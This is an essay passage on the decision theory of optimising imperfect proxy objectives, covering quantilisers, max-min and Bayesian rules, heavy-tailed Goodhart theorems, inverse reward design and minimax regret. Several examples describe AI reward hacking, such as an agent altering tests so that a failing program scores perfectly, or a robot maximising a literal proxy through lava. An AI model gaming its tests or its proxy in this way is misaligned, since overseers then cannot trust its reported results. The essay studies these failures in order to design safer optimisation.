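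Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because the conclusion depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Suppose true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither can be negative, and the constraint is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, which is worse than starting at x = y = 3 but slightly better than starting at x = y = 2, although compactness holds in both cases. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lowest value. Squashing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 keeps the ranking of states the same, so maximising the proxy does the same kind of damage, but compactness fails.

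Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, optimising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they are now. The recommendation example satisfies this condition, because no state with diversity at zero is worth more than 17.3, and the starting state is worth 18.8. Neth points out that the result concerns only the long run, and that the model leaves out uncertainty and any causes of change other than the optimiser.

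Neth's version makes the mechanism more credible because it doesn't require unlimited harm. The mechanism is a good reason to expect errors to be concentrated at high values of U, and so to optimise conservatively, but it is a weaker reason to use the max-min rule. In the recommendation example, the designers should stop at a proxy utility of 10 and avoid anything near 14.1, whereas a quantiliser derived from an average-error bound always keeps the top of the range. If we think that errors grow as resources move towards the proxy, we know something about where the errors are, and a rule that allows them to be anywhere doesn't use that information.

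Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried the unrestricted worst case in an extended version of the model, where the person can change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. The max-min solution is to switch it off at once, for a gain of zero, because the worst possible robot would destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in the proxy. They call this "an unsatisfying and unsurprising result".

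They then assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for the proxy. An attribute's sensitivity is the true utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources the increase requires. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, the efficiency assumption guarantees that small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. In the table's starting state, revenue and engagement have sensitivities of about 0.17, compared with 0.08 for the other two, so they are the right attributes to optimise. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal and the robot should stop.

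Neth objects to a related strategy of theirs, in which the person keeps changing the proxy according to the sensitivities. This strategy requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they lack those measurements. Neth more modestly suggests stopping when things start getting worse. That requires knowing only whether V is rising or falling, though even this may be hard to see if the harm is delayed. Both remedies rely on knowing how the proxy fails or being able to observe it failing, and neither uses a worst case over all errors of a given average size.

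### Too little information for a prior

The remaining defence is that worst-case choice is a reasonable response to ignorance. Economists have a well-developed version of this argument. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also contains 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

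No single probability can explain this. Preferring urn A for both bets implies that red and black each have a chance below one half in urn B, but the two chances must sum to one. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the person has too little information about urn B to form a prior (a single probability distribution over the possibilities), and so considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set.

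Their theorem identifies the preferences that work this way. Most of its conditions are standard, such as being able to rank any two options consistently. Two are distinctive:

- Certainty-independence means that mixing two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, never reverses the preference between them.
- Uncertainty aversion means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

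A person's preferences satisfy all the conditions exactly when that person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed and convex set of priors. Uncertainty aversion allows for hedging. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from urn B has a one in two chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A quantiliser's randomness protects it against the unknown V in a similar way.

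Gilboa and Schmeidler also connect their result to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 considered worst-case solutions generally reasonable when a prior doesn't exist or is unknown. A designer who knows nothing about the error except k could claim to be in that position. The theorem shows that such a designer isn't incoherent, which answers the complaint that max-min choice is simply a mistake.

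The theorem doesn't show that the designer ought to choose this way. Ordinary expected-utility maximisers, whose set contains only one prior, also satisfy its conditions. The theorem also leaves the size of the set open. If utility is proportional to money, someone who thinks the chance of red from urn B is between 40% and 60% would value a bet on red at $40, while someone who allows every chance from 0 to 100% would value it at nothing. Taking the worst V in the whole uncertainty set is like being the second person. It gives full weight to the possibility that the top action is worth −793, just because the average-error bound doesn't exclude it.

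Few designers are that ignorant. They may not be able to put a probability on each V, but most would not believe that a proxy is exactly right about 999 actions and wrong by 798 about the one that happens to score highest. A set of priors that reflected this judgement would be smaller, and the max-min choice over it could be much less cautious.

The later paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates two standards that help show how much ignorance alone can justify. Choosing one option over another is "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other option's lowest.

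Some policies over the 1,000 actions meet the stricter standard. Sampling from the top half gives an average proxy score 1.13 higher than imitation does. Errors within the bound can reduce that advantage by at most 0.80, so this policy beats imitation by at least 0.33 whatever V is. The max-min policy, which samples from the top 62%, also meets the standard, but only by about 0.08.

Whether the max-min policy beats the 99th-percentile action depends on the errors. The max-min policy is far better if V has a spike at that action, and worse by about 1.2 on average if the errors are independent noise. A designer who knows only U, γ and k can therefore justify moving away from imitation without the worst-case rule, but needs that rule to justify stopping at the top 62%.

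## What follows if the error has a probability distribution instead?

A designer who has a joint probability distribution over the true utility V and the errors doesn't need to optimise for the worst case. Given the proxy scores U, each action a has an expected true utility under that distribution, written E[V(a) | U]. The Bayesian rule is to choose the action with the highest expected true utility.

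If the error has a probability distribution instead of being chosen by an adversary, the usual result of decision theory applies again. Some single action does at least as well as any policy, judged by the designer's own probabilities. An agent therefore needs another reason to randomise, such as an opponent who responds to its policy.

### Correcting the scores

The corrected scores also avoid the optimiser's curse, provided that the prior is right. The choice of action depends only on U, so whatever the scores are, the chosen action's true utility equals its corrected score on average. Raw scores lack this property even when they are unbiased, because unbiased scores average V for a given V, whereas the designer knows U and has to infer V. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions with equally spread V and e, the correction halves every score. The ranking stays the same, but the chosen action's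 true utility no longer falls short of its score on average.

The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagines ten boxes of gold coins. Each box's label gives the number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls, and also how many sides the dice had. One box is labelled 50 and used one-sided dice, so it holds exactly 50 coins. The other nine used 20-sided dice and have labels ranging from 36 to 60. The commenter generated all nine of those labels from boxes of 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 holds the most.

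Correcting the 60 requires a prior for how many coins such boxes hold. The dice add noise with a standard deviation of about 8. Someone who expects 45 coins with a standard deviation of 5 should lower the 60 to about 49 and take the box marked 50. With a standard deviation of 7, the corrected value is about 51, so the box marked 60 is the better choice. The correction is the same for nine noisy boxes as for one, because Bayes' rule already accounts for the noise that tends to inflate the mark on the selected box.

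One can also estimate the prior from the options themselves using hierarchical Bayes, which Gelman mentions in *The optimizer’s curse* as one of two remedies that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu proposed in 2007. The nine labels vary only slightly more than they would from the dice alone. This suggests the contents differ by about two coins, and lowers the 60 to about 49. But nine boxes are too few to rule out a standard deviation of 7, so the data don't settle the choice.

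In the failing-program example, a designer might suspect that a perfect test score sometimes comes from tampering, which is worth −10. If the chance of tampering is above 10%, the expected true utility of the top-scoring response is below 8, and the designer should have the agent fix the underlying cause. The suspicion would not change the quantiliser, because k can't represent it.

### What a high score is worth

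In 2023 the AI Safety Camp team, which included Gillen, calculated E[V | U] for several kinds of error, assuming that V and e were independent and that the agent knew both distributions.

Its first family was the generalised normal distributions, whose density is proportional to exp(−|x/c|<sup>β</sup>). Setting the shape parameter β to 2 gives the normal distribution, and setting it to 1 gives the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and exponential tails. Smaller values of β give heavier tails. With both standard deviations set to 1, the team found that expected true utility grows without limit as the score rises, unless the error has both a heavier tail than V and a β of at most 1. For example, an error with β = 1.5 has a heavier tail than a normal V, but expected true utility still grows without limit.

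The team also gave each action a normal error with its own standard deviation, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of about 3.3. The table shows what a score is worth when V is standard normal and the errors are normal, Laplace, or normal with these random standard deviations.

| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Random-spread errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
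| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With Laplace errors, expected true utility levels off at about 1.4 as the score rises. In an exponential tail, each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor, however large the error already is. Once a score is well above any plausible value of V, a higher score implies only a larger error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove an exact version of this for true utility that is uniform between 0 and 1 and error that is exponential with an average of 0.1. Every action scoring above 1 then has an expected true utility of 0.9, so selecting for even higher scores doesn't change the expected result.

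When the spread of the error varies randomly between actions, an action that scores about 2 is a better choice than one that scores 10. A moderate score often belongs to an action with little noise, so it is informative about the action's true value, while an extreme score is mainly evidence that the action was noisy. As in the case Gillen described, the best policy is to take one particular action whose score is somewhat below the highest.

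Lowering the cut-off doesn't always solve the problem. The team's third kind of error mixed three heavy-tailed sources with different averages, and expected true utility then rose and fell several times as the score increased. For example, suppose that V lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and that errors cluster tightly around either 0 or 10. An action that scores 9.6 then probably has an error near 10 and a V of about −0.4, while one that scores 10.4 probably has a V of about 0.4. An action with a middling score can therefore be a bad choice if its score falls just below one of the error clusters.

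### The heavy-tail theorem

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a general result about selecting for high scores, which later became part of the paper by Kwa and colleagues. Suppose that V and e are independent, that V has a finite average, and that the following two conditions hold:

- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high level about twice as often as one error does, so a huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
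- The tail of V is much lighter. For some power p above 1, t<sup>p</sup> × P(V > t)/P(e > t) tends to zero as t grows.

Then

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

In words, actions that pass a high enough threshold are no better on average than actions picked without looking at the score.

The proof uses the fact that conditioning on U ≥ t multiplies the probability of each value v of the true utility V by a factor proportional to P(e > t − v). Because a heavy tail is nearly flat far out, this factor is almost the same for every ordinary v, and the distribution of V hardly changes over those values. Values of v close to t would need almost no error to pass the threshold, but the second condition makes them too rare to matter. V and e could also both be fairly large, but the first condition makes this negligible compared with a single huge error.

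Thomas and Kwa also proved a converse. If P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) tends to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V has no upper limit, then expected true utility grows without limit as the threshold rises. In the normal case, this happens because the tails of both V and e fall so fast that a high total most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high e together.

Independent noise can therefore cancel the gains from optimisation, but it can't make the expected result worse than an average action. If the error is fixed at any value x, passing the threshold requires V ≥ t − x, and a minimum requirement on V can't lower its average. This holds for every x, so it holds overall. The same argument applies to the top scorer in a batch of similar actions. In the example with clustered errors, the actions scoring 9.6 or more are no worse than average as a group, even though an action scoring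 exactly 9.6 is worse than average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that U and V can be negatively correlated among the top scores when the errors follow a power law. This is compatible with the argument above, because expected true utility rises at first and then sinks back towards the average, so over the second stretch a higher score means a lower expected V. Their results suggest that with such errors, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options may be counterproductive when the correlation between U and V is 0.9, as may selecting fewer than the top 14% when it is 0.99. In the 1,000-action example the correlation is only 0.71, yet taking the top action is best. A designer therefore needs some knowledge of the tails, as well as the correlation over ordinary actions, to decide how hard to optimise.

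A reader objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart", arguing that ending up no better than the base policy isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that it could be very bad if the base policy is a powerful system that nobody has yet made safe.

### When the error depends on true utility

Independence is the theorem's weakest assumption. One reviewer gave the example of a proxy that counts smiling faces. Smiles are ordinarily good evidence of happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of smiling faces, where the error looks nothing like random noise. Thomas and Kwa defended independence as a rough starting point, since the features that make a research proposal good, for example, may differ from those that merely impress its evaluators, such as sophisticated wording. They also agreed that the assumption fails in real life.

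If the error is not independent of V, optimisation can do unlimited harm even if the proxy is unbiased for every value of V. Thomas and Kwa constructed an example in which V is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance that it is further than x from zero is e<sup>−x</sup>. Actions with a positive V get a score of exactly V. For a negative V, the error is either V² − V or −(V² − V), with equal probability, so an action with V = −5 scores either 25 or −35. Among actions that score 25 or more, nearly all have a true utility of −5 or lower, and the average is about −6. Raising the threshold lowers the average further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected true utility can fall without limit even when the variance of the error is the same for every V.

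Another example from the discussion of the theorem shows that a more accurate proxy can be worse to optimise. Let true utility V be standard normal, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 2. An action with proxy score U has expected true utility U/5, so higher scores are always better. Now remove the error from every action whose V is below −1 or above 1. No action's error has grown, but the highest scores now come almost entirely from actions with V between −1 and 1, so expected true utility can't get much above 1 however hard one selects.

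*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) covers two cases without the independence assumption. In the first, V and e are jointly normal. E[V | U] is still a straight line, and it slopes upwards unless the error falls by more than one point, on average, for each point that V rises. In the second, V follows an exponential distribution and the error has a heavy tail that depends on V. Optimising the proxy then drives expected true utility to zero, which is the lowest value V can take and well below its average.

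None of this refutes the Bayesian rule, because a designer whose prior included the dependence would recognise extreme scores as a bad sign and choose something else. But the designer has to know about the dependence, which is strongest where there are the fewest labelled examples.

### A prior that is slightly wrong

Gillen warned that the best percentile can be very sensitive to small errors in the assumed distributions of e and especially V. Even a rare flaw in the proxy can change the best percentile sharply. Suppose again that V and e are independent and standard normal, except that one action in a million has a faulty score, whose error has a standard deviation of 100.

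| Proxy score | Expected true utility if the designer ignores the flaw | Actual expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

A sample of 10,000 labelled actions would almost certainly contain no faulty scores. But a search through ten million actions would include about ten with faulty scores, and the highest score would typically be around 150. A designer who ignores the flaw would expect the top-scoring action to be worth about 75, but on average it is worth about zero. If the designer knew about the flaw, they would instead choose an action scoring about 7.5, which would be worth about 3.7.

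Mistakes about V can also reduce the true utility the designer gets. With the random-spread errors, a designer who thought the standard deviation of V was 2 would look for an action with a score a little above 4 and expect a true utility of about 1.7. If the standard deviation is really 1, the expected true utility of that action is only about 0.4, while a score of 2 would have given 0.6.

The AI Safety Camp team saw a general pattern behind such cases. Ideally, the agent would maximise E[V | U] under a distribution that captures everything the designer knows, but in practice it uses an estimated distribution. The resulting estimate is a proxy for the ideal objective, so choosing the action with the highest estimate again favours actions that are overrated, this time because of errors in the prior. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* had made the same complaint, that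 adjusting the estimates just produces new estimates with the same problem.

A distribution over possible priors would add another level and another proxy. The team doubted this would help, because if the extra level captured the designer's knowledge better, the first estimate must have been poor. They still hoped Bayesian reasoning would reduce the problem, since an estimated prior may be much closer to the ideal than the raw proxy. Their best guess was that a good prior would have to include everything the designer knows about where the proxy might fail, even rules such as not killing people.

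### Mixtures of imperfect utilities

Demski had raised a related problem in response to a proposal by Armstrong, who wanted an agent to be uncertain about its objective instead of committing to one. Such an agent gives each candidate utility function a weight and maximises the weighted average. Demski pointed out that the average is another utility function that is only roughly right. If imperfect functions are dangerous to optimise hard, we need some reason to think a mixture of them is safer.

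Giving the true utility function a reasonable weight does not guarantee that the mixture is safe, although a common answer is that it does. The weight only sets the rate at which the agent trades one candidate off against another. Suppose the true function has a weight of 0.4 and two others have 0.3 each. One plan is worth 6 under all three. Another is worth 0 under the true function and 11 under the others. The weighted averages are 6 and 6.6, so the agent picks the second plan, even though the true function has the largest weight. Demski's rough analysis was that only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any consideration.

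Demski softened this in two ways. Candidates that fit the same evidence about human preferences will tend to agree about many plans, so a plan that is excellent under most of them but terrible under the true one may be rare. An agent could also raise each candidate's score to the power of its weight and maximise the product, instead of maximising a weighted sum. The second plan would then score zero. He expected that rule to have problems of its own.

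He also questioned whether the true function is among the candidates, as Bayesian guarantees often require. An agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so it can't hold a full description of that world, and people's preferences may not fit any single utility function. If no candidate is correct, the agent's beliefs may never settle on an answer.

### Calibration and asking for more information

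One remedy for a bad prior is calibration. Demski calls estimates calibrated if there is no systematic way to correct them up or down based on their size. Suppose actions with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates, and its new top choices might then have estimates of about 0.989. Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration, because an agent can keep updating a bad prior and stay biased.

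Demski thinks calibration helps a lot with selection for noise, but not when a proxy breaks down in unfamiliar situations. The learner can correct its high estimates only after seeing them fail. In the example of the rare flaw, it would need to take several actions with enormous scores and observe the results. This is acceptable if the results are merely disappointing, but not if one is irreversible.

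A commenter who debated the point with Demski suggested a more demanding kind of calibration, in which the agent would recognise an action as unlike anything it had seen, widen its range of possible values for that action, and ask its overseer. More generally, an agent that is unsure which utility function is right has a reason to find out. If even one plausible candidate gives a plan very low utility, asking about that plan is very valuable.

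The value of such a question can be calculated in the boxes example. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the best choice is the box marked 50, and the one marked 60 has an expected content of about 49. The box marked 60 might still contain more than 50, so opening it before choosing is worth a little over one coin on average. Another commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends using such checks mostly on the options that look best, then penalising any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

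Demski answered that asking questions takes resources and has diminishing returns. At some point the remaining candidates may differ only in ways that no available evidence can reveal. The agent would then optimise the mixture of those candidates as hard as it could. There are many more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and the candidates' scores differ more on the unfamiliar ones, so the plan with the highest average score is likely to be a strange one that scores very high under most candidates and very low under a few.

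The commenter replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would anticipate this. Before carrying out an unusual plan, it could try to think of a hypothesis that fits all the evidence and under which the plan would be a disaster. If it found one, it would hold back or ask. Demski agreed that the general picture made sense for moderately capable systems, but wanted an argument that it would still hold under strong optimisation. He suggested designing the agent to stick to familiar plans, and thought quantilising followed fairly directly from that aim.

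### Max-min, or a better prior?

An imperfect prior is worth improving, and rough improvements can help a lot. Suppose a designer allows for faulty scores in the ten-million-action search but overestimates their frequency by a factor of 1,000. They would choose an action scoring about 5.8, which is worth 2.9 on average. That is less than the 3.7 available with the right prior, but much better than nothing. The max-min policy, sampling from the top 62% as before, would average 0.44.

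The two approaches don't combine easily either. A designer could correct the scores first and then apply the max-min rule. In the 1,000-action example, halving the scores reduces the average error from 0.80 to 0.56. But it also halves the differences between scores, so the rule becomes more cautious and samples from the top 74%, and average true utility drops from 0.44 to 0.31. The correction works because the remaining errors are unrelated to the corrected scores, which the bound k cannot represent.

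The case for staying close to γ is stronger when the prior omits a failure that the scores don't reveal. Suppose one action in a million has a true utility of −1,000 and a score between 5.75 and 5.85. Ordinary actions fall in that range only about six times in a million, so a designer who picks a score of 5.8 has roughly a one in seven chance of getting the disastrous action, and the expected true utility of that choice is about −135. When sampling from the top 62%, the same action lowers expected true utility by less than 0.002, because the policy makes no action more than 1.6 times as likely as γ does.

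Unlike a prior, a limit on the density ratio gives this protection even if nobody thought of the flaw in advance. But the limit need not be the one the max-min rule chooses. Sampling from the top 1% would lose only 0.1 to the hidden disaster and still average about 1.8. To choose between limits of 1.6 and 100, the designer has to judge how common and how bad such hidden failures might be. The AI Safety Camp team similarly treated conservative methods as possible approximations to what an agent with an ideal prior would do. They set out to compare the methods by their performance over a representative set of situations, but had not finished when they wrote up their work.

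## Is the best worst case the right thing to aim for?

A designer can have a sound uncertainty set and still doubt that the max-min rule makes good use of it. Suppose that only two true utilities are possible, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub>, and that the agent has two actions. (The last column matters later.)

| Action | V<sub>1</sub> | V<sub>2</sub> | V<sub>2</sub> + 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 21 |
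| B | 10 | 0.9 | 20.9 |

### Large gains have no weight

A is worth at least 1 and B is worth at least 0.9, so the max-min rule picks A. The agent gives up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1, and it would still pick A if B were worth nine million under V<sub>1</sub>. An agent that maximised expected utility would pick A only if it were about 99% sure of V<sub>2</sub>.

According to Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, a central objection to the max-min rule is that it depends only on the possibility with the lowest payoff, however much is at stake in the others.

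### The zero point matters

Suppose we now replace V<sub>2</sub> with V<sub>2</sub> + 20. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, including those over gambles, and A still beats B by 0.1 under V<sub>2</sub>. But A's lowest value is still 1, while B's has risen to 10, so the rule now picks B.

The rule originally compared 1 under one function with 0.9 under another, which makes sense only if someone has fixed a common zero for both. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied such decision rules through the axioms they satisfy. The max-min rule violates one of these axioms, which TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) lists as "bonus invariance": a bonus from nature that doesn't depend on what you do shouldn't change your choice.

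After the shift, everything is worth more under V<sub>2</sub> + 20 than anything is under V<sub>1</sub>, so V<sub>1</sub> alone determines the max-min choice. Puppe and Schlag show that the usual axioms for the max-min rule don't justify relying on V<sub>1</sub> alone. When the payoffs in "good" states are all higher than those in "bad" states, a rule that uses only the good states also satisfies Milnor's axioms. The max-min rule follows uniquely only if the ranges of payoffs overlap and one adds Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence axiom.

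### A planner that needed a reference point

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) encountered the zero-point problem while building a cautious robot in *Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass, dirt and its target. The robot later meets lava, which the function doesn't penalise, so it may drive straight through if it maximises the function as written.

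Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she probably chose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, and infers a probability distribution over possible true rewards. Her training map contained no lava, so a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that doesn't, and the robot stays unsure whether the true reward penalises it.

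Maximising the average reward under this distribution would be the same as planning with the mean reward function, which ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of reward functions and had the robot choose the path with the best worst case over the sample. The uncertainty set comes from a probability distribution, so it needs no k.

Their rewards are weighted sums of terrain features, and the zero point of each feature is arbitrary. They point out that if the features are shifted so that some action scores zero, the robot will choose that action unless another is better under every sampled reward. In the two-action example, action A is worth −9 or 0.1 relative to B, so the rule picks B. If we measure relative to A instead, B is worth 9 or −0.1, so the rule picks A.

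They tried three reference points:

- *The starting state.* The robot stays where it is, or tries to, when the sampled rewards disagree strongly.
- *Average behaviour in training.* The robot falls back on terrain like that which it would have crossed by following the proxy in the training environment.
- *The other available paths.* Each sampled reward is measured against a total taken over all possible paths, so the robot favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every sample.

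The second worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training map, so a familiar path usually existed, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. In the main experiments, lava covered 5% of the test map, and the cautious robot entered it less often than one that took the proxy literally. This was true even without a sensor designed to recognise lava, although the cautious robot did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that had to label lava as one of the familiar terrains. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still describes comparison with baseline features as one way to compute a cautious policy.

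A reference point fixes where zero is on the reward scale, but the robot still ignores large gains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, and give the example of "a giant pot of gold".

### Does the problem affect quantilisers?

In Taylor's model, the proxy U fixes the zero point of the true utility V. Adding 20 to V can raise its average error by up to 20, which usually takes it out of the uncertainty set. But this means the error bound k partly measures something irrelevant to choice. If V = U − 0.02 for every action, maximising U also maximises V, yet the error uses up the whole bound of 0.02. A designer who learns about V only by asking people which of two actions is better cannot measure this constant difference.

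Here a reference point helps. Suppose that the designer judges a policy by how much it improves on imitating γ, so that adding a constant to V makes no difference. The error can reduce the advantage of a policy p by at most

k × max<sub>a</sub> |p(a)/γ(a) − 1|

For a quantiliser with q of one half or less, the error can reduce the improvement over imitation by at most k(1/q − 1). With U uniform on [0, 1] under γ and k = 0.02, the quantiliser with q = 0.2 has an average proxy score 0.40 above imitation's, and the error can reduce this improvement by up to 0.08. The guaranteed improvement is therefore 0.32, which is the difference between the guarantees of 0.80 and 0.48 found earlier. No other policy has a higher guaranteed improvement, so the same quantiliser remains best. The designer needs to know only that V is within k of U on average after adding some constant.

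### When the best guarantee is to do nothing

The max-min rule chooses Taylor's option of doing nothing, which is worth zero for certain, whenever every other policy's guarantee is negative. In the example of 1,000 actions with normal errors, the rule chose inaction over a policy that would have gained 2.29 on average. Even a small possible loss can lead to inaction. If an action is worth 100 under V<sub>1</sub> and −0.1 under V<sub>2</sub>, the max-min agent does nothing rather than take it.

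Adding candidate utilities can lower an action's guaranteed utility but never raise it, while the guarantee for doing nothing stays at zero. So a designer who admits to knowing little will tend to get an agent that does nothing. That may be fine for a robot facing unfamiliar terrain, if it can ask someone what to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key. But if nobody is there to answer, the agent's inaction shows only that the designer doesn't know enough to rule out a loss.

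### Which side of the error has a limit?

How cautious the rule is also depends on whether the proxy can miss large harms, large benefits or both. Carey works out the best guarantee in each case. He writes true utility as U plus an unmodelled part I, so I is the error with its sign reversed. All his results assume a limit on the signed average of the error under γ:

E<sub>a∼γ</sub>[e(a)] ≤ k

Unlike Taylor's bound, this one doesn't limit how much the proxy can underrate actions, so that needs a separate assumption.

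If the proxy may underrate an action by at most c but overrate it by any amount, some quantiliser has the best guarantee. The problem is the same as Taylor's with a budget of k + c instead of k, except that every guarantee is c higher. In the uniform example with k = 0.02 and c = 0.1, the best q is about 0.49, with a guarantee of 0.61. Once c reaches 0.48, the best q is 1, which is imitation.

*The proxy may overrate an action by at most c but underrate it by any amount.* Taking the top-scoring action a\* guarantees U(a\*) − c. Imitation guarantees the average proxy score under γ minus k. If c is at least k, the larger of these is the best guarantee any policy can have. A quantiliser with q below 1 does worse than the maximiser because it never takes some of the actions that γ takes. The adversary can give one of those actions a true value far above its proxy score, which lowers the signed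 average error enough that the proxy can overrate every other action by the full c. The quantiliser then loses as much as the maximiser would, but starts from a lower proxy score.

(Carey's theorem for this case claims that no policy can guarantee more than either figure. That can't be right, because each of the two policies attains its own figure. His proof supports the weaker claim that none can beat the larger.)

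*The proxy may be wrong by any amount in either direction.* Here, as before, only imitation has a guarantee.

For the uniform example with k = 0.02, the results are:

| Limit on individual errors | Best policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Never underrates | Quantiliser, q = 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Underrates by at most 0.1 | Quantiliser, q ≈ 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Overrates by at most 0.1 | Maximise U | 0.90 |
| Overrates by at most 0.6 | Imitate γ | 0.48 |
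| None | Imitate γ | 0.48 |

The case for quantilising therefore requires a proxy that may hide terrible harms but not great benefits. It is not enough that the proxy has errors. In the failing-program example, a designer who knew only that no response was overrated by more than 20 points would have the agent alter the tests, as shown earlier. Suppose the designer also knew that the signed average error was 0.2. Altering the tests would still guarantee only −10, while imitation would guarantee 3.84, so the agent would imitate. This one extra fact switches the max-min rule's choice from the most aggressive policy to the most cautious, and the rule doesn't recommend a quantiliser in either case.

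### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what an action is worth and what the best available action is worth under the same true utility. The minimax-regret rule picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the two-action example:

| Action | Regret under V<sub>1</sub> | Regret under V<sub>2</sub> | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

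The rule picks B. Adding 20 to both values under V<sub>2</sub> also raises the best value under V<sub>2</sub> by 20, so the regrets and the choice don't change.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, recommend minimax regret for planning when rewards are uncertain. They regard max-min policies as conservative because such policies optimise against the worst possible reward function even if no policy could have done well under it. Minimax regret penalises a policy only where another would have done better. It also guarantees that if a policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whatever the true reward.

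But comparing regrets under different utilities still requires a common unit. Dividing V<sub>1</sub> by 100 again changes none of the preferences it represents. A's largest regret is then 0.09 and B's is 0.1, so the rule now picks A. Puppe and Schlag make the related point that the axioms single out minimax regret only if payoffs in different states can be compared.

The choice between two actions can also depend on a third that the agent doesn't take. Add an action C, worth −100 under V<sub>1</sub> and 20 under V<sub>2</sub>. The largest regrets become 19 for A, 19.1 for B and 110 for C. If the agent must pick a single action, it now picks A instead of B, because C is the best action under V<sub>2</sub> and A falls slightly less short of it there than B does. According to Puppe and Schlag's characterisation, minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the max-min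 rule satisfies. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, which covers new actions that aren't uniquely best in any state. However, it satisfies a stronger independence axiom than the max-min rule does, one that allows bonuses to differ between states.

#### Regret with an average-error bound

The uniform example with 1,000 equally likely actions and k = 0.02 suggests that minimax regret does not make quantilisers less cautious. Here, as in Taylor's model, k bounds the average size of the error.

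| Policy | Largest regret if U never underrates | Largest regret if U may underrate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate γ | 0.52 | 20.5 |
| Sample from the top fifth | 0.20 | 20.0 |
| Take the top action | 20.0 | 20.0 |

If the proxy never underrates an action, the best action's true utility is at most about 1. The adversary can keep that value at about 1 while using its budget on the actions the policy favours. A policy's largest regret is then 1 minus its max-min guarantee, to within 0.001, so the quantiliser with q = 0.2 is essentially the best policy whether the aim is to maximise the guarantee or to minimise the largest regret.

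If the proxy may underrate actions, the adversary can do more damage by making one action worth 20 points more than its score. Every policy misses most of that gain, because none can put much probability on all 1,000 actions at once. No policy gets its largest regret below about 19.9, so minimax regret gives little basis for choosing between them. The max-min rule avoids this problem because raising an action's true utility can't lower a guarantee. To make minimax regret useful here, the designer needs a limit on hidden benefits, much as Carey's quantiliser does.

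#### What it costs to compute

Minimax regret is also harder to compute than max-min, at least in problems where actions lead from one state to another. Regan and Boutilier found max-min policies by solving a pair of linear programs. For minimax regret, they couldn't split the problem into a separate decision for each step, because the adversary could then use a different reward function at each step, which would make it too powerful.

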